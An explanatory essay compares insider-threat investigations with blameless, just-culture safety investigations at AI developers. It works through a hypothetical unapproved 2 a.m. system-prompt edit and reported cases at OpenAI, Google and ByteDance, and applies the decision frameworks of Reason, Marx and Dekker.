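# Insider-threat investigation and just culture in how AI developers handle incidents

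## Two kinds of inquiry after an AI failure

When an AI system fails in public, the company that built it has to find out why, and it can do so through an insider-threat investigation or a safety investigation. An insider-threat investigation is a confidential inquiry into whether a member of staff caused harm or broke rules. Security, legal and personnel staff usually run it. An insider is anyone who could misuse their legitimate access to an organisation's systems or information, on purpose or by negligence. A safety investigation looks for causes and ways to prevent a repeat, without trying to assign fault. It depends on a just culture, a policy under which an organisation does not punish honest errors but does punish recklessness and deliberate harm. Both kinds of inquiry are older than AI. Most of the difficulty arises because both need the help of the same few engineers.

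In a hypothetical case similar to what happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, a company runs a chatbot that millions of people use. Overnight, the chatbot starts giving a political answer that nobody at the company approved, and by morning users are posting screenshots. The logs show that at 2 a.m. someone used an engineer's account to add one sentence to the system prompt, with no recorded approval from a second person.

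A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The company's servers place it before the user's first message in every new conversation, so a sentence added to it affects all new conversations as soon as the servers load it. Editing the prompt takes a minute and doesn't require retraining the model. A training run, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, can take weeks on expensive hardware, with many people watching. The usual safeguard against a bad edit is code review, in which a second engineer must approve a change before it goes live, but a company may not think to review a prompt this way because it is written in plain English.

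The repair is just as fast, since someone can restore the old prompt in minutes and stop the political answers. But the company still does not know what happened, and in the rush it may have disturbed the records it needs to find out.

### Sabotage, a careless change or a process gap

The log entry is consistent with three explanations. A good way to sort them is the decision tree that the psychologist James Reason (1997) drew in *Engineering a Safety Culture* for judging how much blame a person deserves for an unsafe act. The tree starts with whether the person intended the act and whether they intended the result.

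If the answer is yes both times, the likely cause is sabotage, a deliberate act by which an insider means to damage a system, a project or the company. The engineer might have a grudge, or a political group might have paid her. The company then has to cut off the account, copy the logs before anyone can alter them, and check what else she touched, since a person who can edit one prompt can often edit others. Reason thought such acts likely to be criminal and probably beyond what an organisation can deal with internally, which brings in lawyers and perhaps the police. (A thief with the engineer's password would leave the same log entry, so the company has to rule that out as well.)

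In a careless change, someone skips or ignores a required check without malice. Suppose the engineer was testing how the chatbot handles political questions, wrote a trial instruction, and pushed it to the live product at the end of a long shift without waiting for a reviewer. Once it is clear that a rule was broken, the next question in Reason's tree is whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the act is a possible reckless violation. If they were not, for example because no reviewer works at night and the team has to ship urgent fixes anyway, Reason classes it as a system-induced violation. The company has to establish which it was before deciding on discipline, and if the system induced the violation, the company also has to repair the rule.

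A process gap is a missing or weak procedure that let an ordinary action cause harm. For example, the company may never have required review for prompts, or its editing tool may make the test and live versions look alike. Reason recommends Neil Johnston's substitution test, in which investigators imagine someone with comparable training and experience in the engineer's place and consider whether that person would have acted differently. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the engineer serves no purpose. Dismissing the engineer would leave the gap open for whoever works the next night shift, so the company has to change the tool or the procedure.

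These categories overlap. A saboteur also needs a weakness to exploit, and if one account can change the product for millions of people without a second person's approval, the company has something to fix regardless of who made the change. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, held that nearly all adverse events combine "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, with "latent conditions" that designers and managers left behind earlier. An engineer who sincerely believed the political answer was correct and wanted users to have it does not fit well in any category. She intended the result and broke the rules to get it, but she did not think of it as damage.

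### The two inquiries side by side

Some of the most detailed manuals for insider-threat work come from the American government. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) tells federal agencies with classified information to combine records from security, personnel, counterintelligence and computer-audit offices, typically in one "hub". The hub's staff can open a preliminary inquiry or pass it to trained investigators. Employees sign agreements acknowledging that the agency monitors their network activity and can use it against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Written procedures must ensure that an inquiry does not taint evidence or jeopardise a later prosecution. The guide is written for agencies, but it offers the same practices for sensitive unclassified information. Private firms get similar advice about who should take part. Inside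 Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes January 2026 guidance in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends programmes that combine physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness.

On the safety side, software engineers are most familiar with the blameless postmortem, a written review of a failure that assumes the people involved acted in good faith on what they knew. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers work, asks for a record of the incident, its impact, its root causes and the follow-up actions. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post by the engineer John Allspaw about the online marketplace where he worked, is more specific about testimony, saying that engineers should be able to give a detailed account,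 without fear of retribution, of what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed.

| | Insider-threat investigation | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Establish whether a member of staff caused the harm or broke rules | Find the causes and prevent a repeat |
| Who runs it | Security, legal and personnel staff | Engineers who know the system, often including those involved |
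| Who hears about it | Only people who need the information for their task | Everyone who could learn from it |
| Questions to staff | What did you do, on whose authority, and who can confirm it? | What did you see, expect and assume at each step? |
| Use of the answers | Possible evidence for dismissal, a lawsuit or a prosecution | Material for a written review that colleagues read, with no punishment for honest error |
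| Success | The company knows who did it, can prove it, and has cleared everyone else | The same edit can no longer reach users, whoever makes it |

### Where they collide

The two kinds of inquiry conflict in the first hours after an incident. If the prompt changed at 2 a.m., a safety investigator would write to the whole team that morning, asking everyone to note down what they remember before it fades. That message would also warn a saboteur, and one with administrator rights can respond by deleting logs, wiping a laptop or agreeing on a story with a friend. A security investigator would therefore say nothing until someone has copied the evidence. How long that takes depends on how the company keeps its records. The silence may be short if the logs already go to a store that the prompt team cannot alter, but it may last longer if the suspect runs the log server.

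Staff notice, though, when a colleague's account stops working, the colleague disappears into a meeting with lawyers, and nobody explains. Allspaw describes a cycle that tends to follow. Management punishes or shames an engineer, trust falls, and engineers withhold details to protect themselves. Management then knows less about how people really do the work, and errors become more likely. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, the safety writer Sidney Dekker asks whether staff can supply incident data in good faith or whether someone will use it against them. The engineer who skipped review has a reason to say as little as possible. If her colleagues all skip review at night, so do they, and that habit is exactly what a safety investigator needs to hear about. In aviation, SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* likewise holds that unfair blame reduces cooperation, trust and reporting.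 Allspaw, writing as a practitioner, offers a plausible mechanism but no measurements of how large the effect is.

In Google's account, one of its engineers pushed a release that took down a critical service for four minutes, and he rolled it back at once. He described the episode at a company-wide meeting in 2014, and received two bonuses from his peers and applause from thousands of colleagues. An engineer would be unlikely to get that reception during an insider-threat investigation, while security staff were copying everyone's hard drives.

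The two kinds of inquiry also differ in how widely they share written findings. Google's teams circulate a first draft internally, ask senior engineers to check it, and then share the review with the widest audience that would benefit. An insider-threat investigation works on a need-to-know basis, sharing information only with people who require it for their task. A saboteur who read a circulated draft would learn how much the investigators had found. Secrecy also protects the person under investigation. The National Insider Threat Task Force warns that monitoring data can damage a person's reputation, and the person who made the 2 a.m. edit may have done nothing worse than use a confusing tool.

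Each method can also miss what the other would catch. Reviewers who assume good faith will take a saboteur's lie for an honest account of what made sense at the time. Investigators looking for a culprit may stop once they find one. Reason complained that people who locate error in individuals often look no further than the immediate unsafe act. He pointed out that this suits managers, who have an interest in separating the act from any institutional responsibility.

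In the 2 a.m. case, the witness, the investigator and the suspect may well be the same person. The engineer whose account made the edit is the best witness to what was on the screen. If only a few people understand the tool that sends prompts to the live product, the company would also ask her to help trace the fault. Allspaw argues that engineers are the greatest experts in their own errors and should be heavily involved in devising the remedies. But her access to that tool is also why security staff suspect her. Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, advised extra caution with system administrators and other privileged users. The 2024 federal guide goes further and tells agencies to keep the details of their monitoring plans from the technical staff who install the monitoring software, because those offices have the most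 privileged users. The company may lose the one person who can explain the log entry if it takes the engineer off the inquiry, but keeping her on means that a possible culprit helps write the findings.

### Where the two traditions come from

Insider-threat programmes developed in government and corporate security. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) dates the university's work to 2001, when it began with the US Secret Service, and the guide by Cappelli and colleagues came out of the same university four years later. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed on 7 October 2011 and which opens the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), requires every federal agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks to run an insider-threat programme. It also bars these programmes from trying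 to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. The presidential memorandum that followed names espionage, violence and unauthorised disclosure as the dangers. By 2016 contractors with classified work also had to run programmes. CISA publishes a voluntary guide for everyone else, first issued in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the September 2026 revision adds material on AI, but this material concerns people using AI to manipulate or deceive, which is a different problem from a developer's own staff being able to alter its product.

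Just culture began in aviation, and NHS Wales' *A Guide to a Just Culture* credits Reason's 1997 book with the first fully developed theory of it. Reason had looked at how airlines and NASA persuade crews to report their own mistakes, and he concluded that people do so only where they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. He considered a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because a small proportion of unsafe acts, including sabotage, deserve sanctions. Three years later he made the argument to doctors in the BMJ, citing an earlier analysis of aviation maintenance that judged some 90% of quality lapses blameless. That figure describes maintenance lapses in the 1990s and can't be used to estimate how likely an unapproved political edit is to be blameless. Software engineers adopted the idea later. Allspaw's post first appeared in 2012, according to Etsy (2016), and Google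 traces its own blameless culture to healthcare and avionics. Reason's decision tree starts with intent, whereas Google's postmortem process assumes good intent. This hardly matters for an ordinary outage, but for the 2 a.m. edit it skips the question of whether anyone meant to do it.

There are three positions on what the company should do first. One is to treat the staff who had access as possible suspects until it has secured the evidence, because a saboteur who keeps that access can do more harm and hide what he has already done. Another is to protect candid testimony from the start, because most failures are not malicious and only the people involved can explain them. The third is to run two inquiries with separate staff and records, and to decide in advance what evidence is enough to move a case from one to the other.

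## The case for treating staff as possible suspects

The argument for putting security first is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others, and it does not depend on sabotage being likely. A company that waits three days to ask the prompt team what they remember loses some detail, but if one of the team is a saboteur, asking on the first morning may alert that person, who could then delete the logs and leave nobody able to establish what happened.

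People who favor treating staff as possible suspects also point to how much an AI developer has to lose. Much of its value is stored in files. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves, gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. Anyone who can alter the weights or the system prompt can change what millions of people read. An outsider has to break in first, whereas an employee already has a password and knows which systems matter. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 American survey in which insiders were the known or suspected cause of 20% of electronic crime events. About 30% of respondents thought insider attacks did more damage than outside attacks. These figures don't make an insider the most likely explanation for a strange event at an AI company,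 but a security manager could reasonably reply that 20% is too high to rule out an insider before copying the logs.

### What insiders can reach

Former OpenAI staff have described how wide an employee's access can be. In a Reuters report that NDTV carried in autumn 2026, five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, although employees often modified them. These tools included the sandboxes, closed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. The five also said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, in some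 cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

One of the two named critics, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a researcher at OpenAI in 2023 when he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He gave it to some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. The other, Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

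OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, the shared repository holds no model weights, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said the hacker in 2023 reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This does not settle how much sensitive research those channels held. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

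Most of the critics are anonymous, and OpenAI disputes how much the shared repository exposed. If the critics are right, an insider-threat investigation is more necessary but also harder, because nearly every engineer who could reach a file is a possible suspect. Outsiders can also look like insiders. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. The former employees wanted access narrowed in advance, which a company can do without suspecting anyone in particular.

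### From the alert to the police

The guide by Gardner and colleagues at CERT, Carnegie Mellon's long-running group of insider-threat researchers, gives a detailed public account of how to run an insider-threat investigation. It is the seventh edition of one that Cappelli and colleagues began in 2005. Its method differs from the usual handling of computer incidents, which involves many people. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues for the US standards agency, advises organisations to build incident response into all their operations, with a part for every function of the agency's cybersecurity framework, from governance to recovery (NIST, 2025). An insider-risk team responds to similar events, but because it suspects a colleague, it tries to involve as few people as it can.

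The inquiry starts with an alert, which may come from a monitoring tool or a person. In the CERT researchers' outline for sabotage, a manager reports troubling behaviour to the personnel department, which tells the computer-security and insider-risk teams. Those teams then examine the employee's online activity. The signs the researchers link to sabotage include repeated policy violations, disruptive behaviour and poor job performance. At an AI developer, the first sign may instead be a strange answer from a chatbot.

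A company should decide before any incident who will take part in an inquiry, who will have authority and who will decide the outcome. If it waits until an incident happens, it will have to ask around, and everyone it asks will then know that there is an inquiry. CISA's January 2026 guidance on insider-threat teams also has organizations plan and choose members before any incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

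Next, the company assembles a small closed team. It does this before collecting evidence because a request for evidence can reveal the inquiry. In Gardner and colleagues' approach, departments across the company contribute data and ideas, but only a core group receives and analyses them. Each department has one trusted contact, who has passed a background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers found that such programmes had the fewest complications when they reported directly to the head of the organisation. Programmes under the IT department tended to concentrate on tools and data, and those under personnel on managing people. The suspect may also be able to read the team's messages, since system administrators and assistants often have access to other people's email, and one of them may be the suspect or a friend of the suspect. The researchers therefore recommend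 encryption, and a fallback in case the insider can listen in on online meetings.

The team then secures the logs without alerting anyone. In the researchers' example, a team that wants the login times of one person in accounting asks for the records of the whole department and another team, then narrows them down itself. Random audits during the year also make these requests look routine. In the 2 a.m. case, the team might ask for a month of logs from the prompt team and two neighbouring teams. The team does this early because someone could delete the logs, whereas interviews can wait. The records should show who acted, what they did and whether it worked, when, and from which machine. They can also clear an innocent engineer, for example by showing that someone used her password from a computer in another country.

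The team starts removing the suspect's access only after that, because a login that stops working would also warn them. CISA's September 2026 revision of its guide covers this stage and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, has new content on hostile departures. For dismissals, the guide advises employers to coordinate with IT and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment and allow no unescorted visits afterwards, according to *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (Arries, 2026). For an inquiry still under way, removing access by risk would mean starting with the permissions that could do the most damage. The team has to restrict access earlier if the suspect could strike again the same night. In the 2 a.m. case, the company could freeze prompt changes for everybody, which is a normal reaction to a bad release and would not single out the suspect.

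Investigators interview the suspect late because their questions reveal what they have found, and because they need the records first to test the answers. Google's early interview of the software engineer Linwei Ding gave him time to prepare his exit. In December 2023 Google learned that Ding had uploaded some files, and an internal investigator confronted him. According to court documents described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he said that he had uploaded them as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Prosecutors alleged that in the same week he had a colleague scan his badge three times to make it look as if he was in the building, and that he soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google found out that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as the chief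 executive of a Chinese company, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. The FBI still arrested him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

A company usually goes to the police last, when it can show them a specific act and intact evidence of it. Gardner and colleagues want lawyers involved from the start so that the team preserves evidence to legal standards. If the crime is obvious, the company may call the police on the first day, but it then has to agree with them on when to confront or dismiss the suspect.

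### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI followed much of this procedure in autumn 2026, after it found a hidden microphone. On 30 September, a specialist team searching an executive conference room in San Francisco for surveillance equipment found a recorder in a USB port on the back of a television, according to Daily Pakistan (2026). The recorder was the size of a thumb and wrapped in toilet paper, and nobody could read its encrypted data, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. The FBI thinks someone installed it around 28 September. Staff used the room to discuss research, product plans and business development. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and its investigators used the company's own AI models to examine copies of the stored data and trace the device's origin.

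The room had no security camera, so OpenAI added one, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The FBI says it recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, entering the room on 5 October and looking behind the television. The same day, he left his bag unattended elsewhere in the offices. Security staff opened it and found his ID, his wallet and a similar recorder, according to the criminal complaint summarised in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

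Older records also pointed to him. Footage from other cameras showed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use the room. Prosecutors also allege that he asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the location of executives' meetings. An account associated with his spouse had sent a chatbot prompts about building and disguising a continuous recorder.

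OpenAI restricted the engineer's access to its systems and offices in stages, then suspended it, placed him on leave and took back his equipment. It agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and dismissed him on 9 October, the day agents arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. He first appeared in court on 13 October, and a detention hearing was due on 19 October.

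According to a court filing described in the later Reuters report that NDTV carried, Alfozan allegedly used the internal tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly kept in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to hire him for an AI company starting up there. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. The law presumes him innocent, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

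If OpenAI had told all its staff about the recorder on 30 September, whoever planted it would presumably not have gone back to look for it. If the allegations hold, staying silent produced some of the best evidence in the case. But the case suits a closed inquiry unusually well. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television, so it was clearly put there on purpose, whereas the 2 a.m. edit could still be an honest mistake. The investigators could also identify a suspect from cameras and records without asking his colleagues how they work.

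### Tampering at ByteDance, and how theft differs

In a dispute with a former intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, TikTok's owner ByteDance alleges that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research project's model training. It says he did this because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August. In October, rumours spread on Chinese social media that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processing units, the chips used to train models, and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated but confirmed that it had dismissed someone for "maliciously interfering" with a training task.

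By late November ByteDance had sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and the Haidian District court in Beijing had accepted the case (Chen, 2024). ByteDance also claimed 20,000 yuan in expenses, and said the tampering had affected a research initiative in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024). Legal experts thought the sum fitted the direct losses, including wasted computing power. Before suing, ByteDance had reported Tian to his university and to two Chinese business-ethics associations. According to an unnamed internal source in the Chinese press, he repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations, which led the company to sue.

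If ByteDance is right, an intern kept tampering with a training project into a second month. That is plausible, because a failed training run often looks like an ordinary bug. Colleagues looking for the bug would naturally have discussed it with the rest of the team, including the person causing it. Security staff ask for closed inquiries because of situations like this. But the published reports of the act and its motive come from ByteDance's disciplinary notice and press accounts of its claims, which the accused man denies.

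Several of the better-known insider cases at AI companies are about theft. Prosecutors said that Ding, a former Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. According to the indictment described in Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, he copied text into Apple's Notes application and turned it into PDFs to get past Google's data-loss controls. In August 2025, xAI alleged in a civil suit that its former engineer Xuechen Li had copied confidential files about Grok before a planned move to OpenAI.

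A company that is good at catching thieves may still be poor at recognising sabotage. A thief normally wants the model to keep working, so he leaves the original alone, and the evidence against him is a copy somewhere it should not be. A saboteur changes the original, and investigators have to pick out his change from thousands of legitimate ones. Theft, unlike sabotage, also tends to happen around a known date. When an employee with access to trade secrets resigns, Gardner and colleagues advise checking the logs for the 30 days before and after the resignation.

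### Innocent suspects and rare saboteurs

Gardner and colleagues accept that nobody can fully retract an accusation. Even if the inquiry clears the suspect, the people who heard about it will remember, and her career may not recover. They treat this as another reason to keep the inquiry secret. It is a good reason while the inquiry stays secret, but an engineer who loses permissions week by week will notice, and so will the people who sit near her.

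Secrecy also keeps the suspect from offering an explanation that might end the matter. Suppose the engineer in the 2 a.m. case thought she was editing the test version. She could quickly say so, and the logs might support her account. The researchers recommend that investigators look for evidence against guilt as well as for it. That should make an inquiry fairer, but investigators who can't speak to the suspect or her team may not know where to find such evidence. A finding reached in private may also not settle the matter. The AZB notes that three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed over alleged breaches of its rules on sensitive information have publicly disputed the circumstances.

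No one knows how often suspicion falls on the wrong person. CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents can't be used to estimate this, because it includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It is a reasonable source for how insider attacks unfold, but it leaves out every inquiry that cleared someone and every employee who showed the same warning signs and did no harm. Repeated policy violations are one such sign, and half the prompt team would show it if they regularly skipped review at night.

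Counts of insider incidents also combine events that a company would treat very differently. CERT's definition of an insider threat covers accidents and workplace violence as well as sabotage, fraud and theft. Arries reports research cited by CISA in which the average annual cost of insider incidents rose from $16.2 million to $17.4 million between 2023 and 2024, but readers can't tell from such a total how much sabotage there was. Few AI developers have publicly accused anyone of damaging a model from inside. Some may have kept such cases quiet, so the public record probably understates the number. If saboteurs are even roughly as rare as that record suggests, a fairly accurate alarm will still flag mostly innocent people.

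The argument about irreversible mistakes still holds, because it doesn't depend on sabotage being common, but these points limit what it can justify. The risk of losing evidence is a reason to copy the logs quietly and restrict the most dangerous permissions, and a well-prepared company may manage both within a day. It is a much weaker reason to keep a whole team uninformed afterwards. In the research that CISA cites, the average insider incident took 81 days to contain. If the team were kept uninformed for about that long, safety investigators would be asking people about events from nearly three months earlier.

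Gardner and colleagues also list harms that an insider-risk programme can itself cause, which can add to the risk it is supposed to reduce. It can interfere with legitimate whistleblowing, and employees may not trust the company to treat whistleblowers fairly even where separate procedures exist. It can also strain relations between managers and their staff, who may come to see the programme's investigators as adversaries.

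### Whether support from an employer lowers the risk

CERT has studied whether better treatment of staff reduces misconduct. Its researchers used a concept from organisational psychology called perceived organisational support, which is roughly how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. They want companies to combine support with surveillance and punishment, on the theory that support gives people less reason to do harm while surveillance and punishment deter them through fear.

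Three CERT researchers studied three incidents in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately done harm. Using public sources such as press reports and books, they rated each insider from −2 to +2 on perceived support, engagement with the job and connectedness with colleagues. They rated the early, middle and late periods of each case separately and settled the scores by discussion. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connectedness in one. Gardner and colleagues concede that nobody can generalise from three cases. A more basic problem is that the researchers chose insiders who were already disgruntled. A person with a grudge against an employer is unlikely to feel well supported by it, so the main result was nearly guaranteed.

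The other project was a survey of organisations in an information-sharing group for people who run insider-risk programmes. It combined 36 standard questions about perceived support with 22 questions about how often insiders misbehaved on computers, on a scale from "never" to at least once a day. The researchers received 23 responses. Organisations with higher support reported less misbehaviour, with a slope of −1.04 that was statistically significant at the 95% level. Taken at face value, one more point of support went with about one point less of misbehaviour, which is a large difference on a five-point scale. (The support axis on the researchers' graph runs up to 8, although they describe a scale of 1 to 5, so it is hard to know what one point means.)

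The survey had only twenty-three responses, apparently from people who run the programmes rather than from a sample of the workforce. If the same person rated both how supportive the organisation was and how badly its insiders behaved, generally gloomy or cheerful respondents would produce a correlation even if support had no effect on behaviour. Causation could also run the other way, if managers become less supportive after catching people breaking rules. The survey measured everyday computer misbehaviour, which may have little to do with whether someone will sabotage a model. Gardner and colleagues cite other studies that link engagement and connectedness at work to less counterproductive behaviour, so the general idea has support beyond these two projects, but the evidence about saboteurs is thin. ByteDance's account of its intern, who allegedly acted out of resentment over resources,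 fits the theory, but it is a single contested allegation.

The researchers' advice on balancing restrictions with incentives is more directly useful to an AI company. They think rule-bound workplaces may do well with mostly restrictions and sanctions. Workplaces that depend on innovation can need a larger share of positive incentives, especially where sought-after staff might feel alienated and move to a competitor. AI developers fit this second description fairly well. An engineer who spends weeks as a suspect over a mistake may leave for another laboratory.

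## The case for protecting candid testimony

People who would put testimony first argue that logs leave out facts the company needs to prevent the next bad edit. In the 2 a.m. case, the records can show whose account added the sentence, from which machine, and that nobody approved it. But only the engineer and her colleagues can explain that she mistook the live window for the test one, or that her manager had told her to stop waking reviewers over small edits. If they could lose their jobs for answering honestly, they have good reason to leave such details out.

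Investigators who already know the outcome also tend to misread the records. Braun (2026), in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, notes that hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one piece of data that mattered, and that data can be available when no one is in a position to notice it. Suppose a monitoring tool flagged the edit at 2:04. The next morning, this looks like a warning that the engineer ignored. She might explain that the tool sends hundreds of alerts a night and that everyone on the team has muted it, and the company would then know that it needs to fix the alerts.

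Protecting candid testimony can also prevent a mistake that is hard to reverse. Security staff worry that an early question will lead someone to delete the logs. Reason quotes Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped run aviation reporting programmes and thought that disciplining one person over a report could stop the flow of useful reports. That loss may be harder to repair, because a company can copy its logs in an afternoon but may need years to get a team to speak openly again.

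### Telling an error from recklessness

Much of Reason's decision tree depends on judgement, and he suggested leaving some of it to a "jury" of the person's peers. They would apply the substitution test by judging whether a comparable colleague would have acted differently. He also suggested that investigators ask the peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

If a person fails the substitution test, investigators next look for faults in the person's training, selection or experience. Under the decision tree, they consider possible negligence only if they find no such faults. Reason's example is the technician whose wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained colleague would have done the job differently, but this man had largely taught himself, without adequate supervision, so Reason attributed the error to the system.

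Reason and Alan Hobbs later added a foresight test, described in the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Investigators ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as continuing to work while exhausted after a double shift. An engineer who edits a live prompt at the end of a long night might fail this test. Investigators still apply the substitution test afterwards, because the company's rota may have left her no choice.

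David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought these ideas from aviation to hospitals, distinguishes three categories in AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007): human error, which is inadvertent; at-risk behaviour, which means taking shortcuts; and reckless behaviour, which means choosing to put others in harm's way. In *Just Culture*, he says a manager should console the person who made an error, coach the person who took a shortcut, and sanction the person who was reckless. Shortcuts and recklessness differ in the person's state of mind. Someone taking a shortcut either doesn't see the risk or wrongly thinks it justified, whereas a reckless person sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead.

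The 2 a.m. edit could fall into any of the three, depending on what the engineer knew.

| What happened | Reason's tree | Marx's category and response |
|---|---|---|
| She thought she was editing the test version, and the two screens look alike | Blameless error, if her peers could have made it too | Human error: console her and change the screens |
| She knew the prompt was live, but the team always skips review at night because no reviewer is working | System-induced violation | At-risk behaviour: coach the team and find a night reviewer |
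| She knew the prompt was live, a reviewer was on duty, and a similar edit had caused trouble a week earlier | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behaviour: sanction her |

The log entry would be the same in each case. Investigators can check parts of her story, for example by looking at the two screens or asking who else skips review, but they depend mostly on her to learn what she believed at 2 a.m. That dependence is a strong reason to make it safe for her to talk. It also weakens the tests, since anyone who has read them knows that "I thought it was the test version" is the answer that gets sympathy.

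Marx also wants managers to ignore how badly things turned out. He would apply the same sanction to a reckless act whether or not it did any harm, because people control their choices and not the results. Under this rule, the company's treatment of the engineer shouldn't depend on how many users posted screenshots. Marx concedes that after a big event the press, prosecutors and perhaps politicians will look for somebody to blame. Reason cites a respectable argument on the other side, a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning that in some jobs the potential consequences are so serious that one failure to meet the standard justifies dismissal. An executive might say this of a product that millions of people use. Reason answered that everyone in a safety-critical job will fall short at some time, so an employer that followed the ruling consistently would have to sack them all.

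### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker has objected that tests like these distract from the more important question of who decides. In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009), he argued that no act is an error or an offence until someone with authority classifies it as one. In the 2 a.m. case, the person deciding whether the engineer was reckless could be the executive who refused to pay for a night reviewer.

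Marx's own examples lend Dekker some support. Marx says everyone in a hospital would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, but doctors on ward rounds probably clean their hands only about half as often as the standard requires, and nobody even coaches them. He concludes that the local culture decides what counts as reckless. He also found that hospital staff judged a doctor and a nurse very differently for the same lapse. AI developers could easily judge a famous researcher and a contractor just as differently. They also have few settled norms, since companies have been editing system prompts for only a few years.

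Reason's jury of peers is a partial answer, because it takes the decision away from managers. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests choosing in advance who will judge culpability, such as a team from safety, operations, management and personnel. Neither arrangement works easily in a small group. If five people know how to edit the prompt and all five skip review at night, a jury of the other four will probably find that anyone would have done the same, which may well be true but would also clear the jurors.

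### How aviation protects a report

Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots in the United States send written reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which does. Christensen (2007), a Danish regulator, traces the system in *Learning from Incidents* to an airliner that hit high ground on its approach to Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. According to Reason, NASA's staff first screen out reports of accidents and crimes. They telephone the reporter to confirm receipt, remove the identifying details, enter the rest in a database and destroy the original. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty chart, they alert whoever can fix it.

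In return, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The FAA circular that Reason quoted in 1997 attached several conditions to this:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
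- The person sent the report within ten days.

An engineer who mistook the live prompt for the test version would qualify under terms like these, but the one who knowingly skipped review would not, because she acted deliberately. An AI company that copied the American terms would therefore not protect anyone who admitted to the team's habit of skipping review.

A Danish law that came into force in August 2001 set a different limit on protection. According to Global Aviation Information Network, an air traffic controller who reports an event within 72 hours has immunity from penal and disciplinary measures, unless the event was an accident or involved deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. This immunity would cover skipping a review. The law also made it an offence to fail to report an event or to break the promise of confidentiality.

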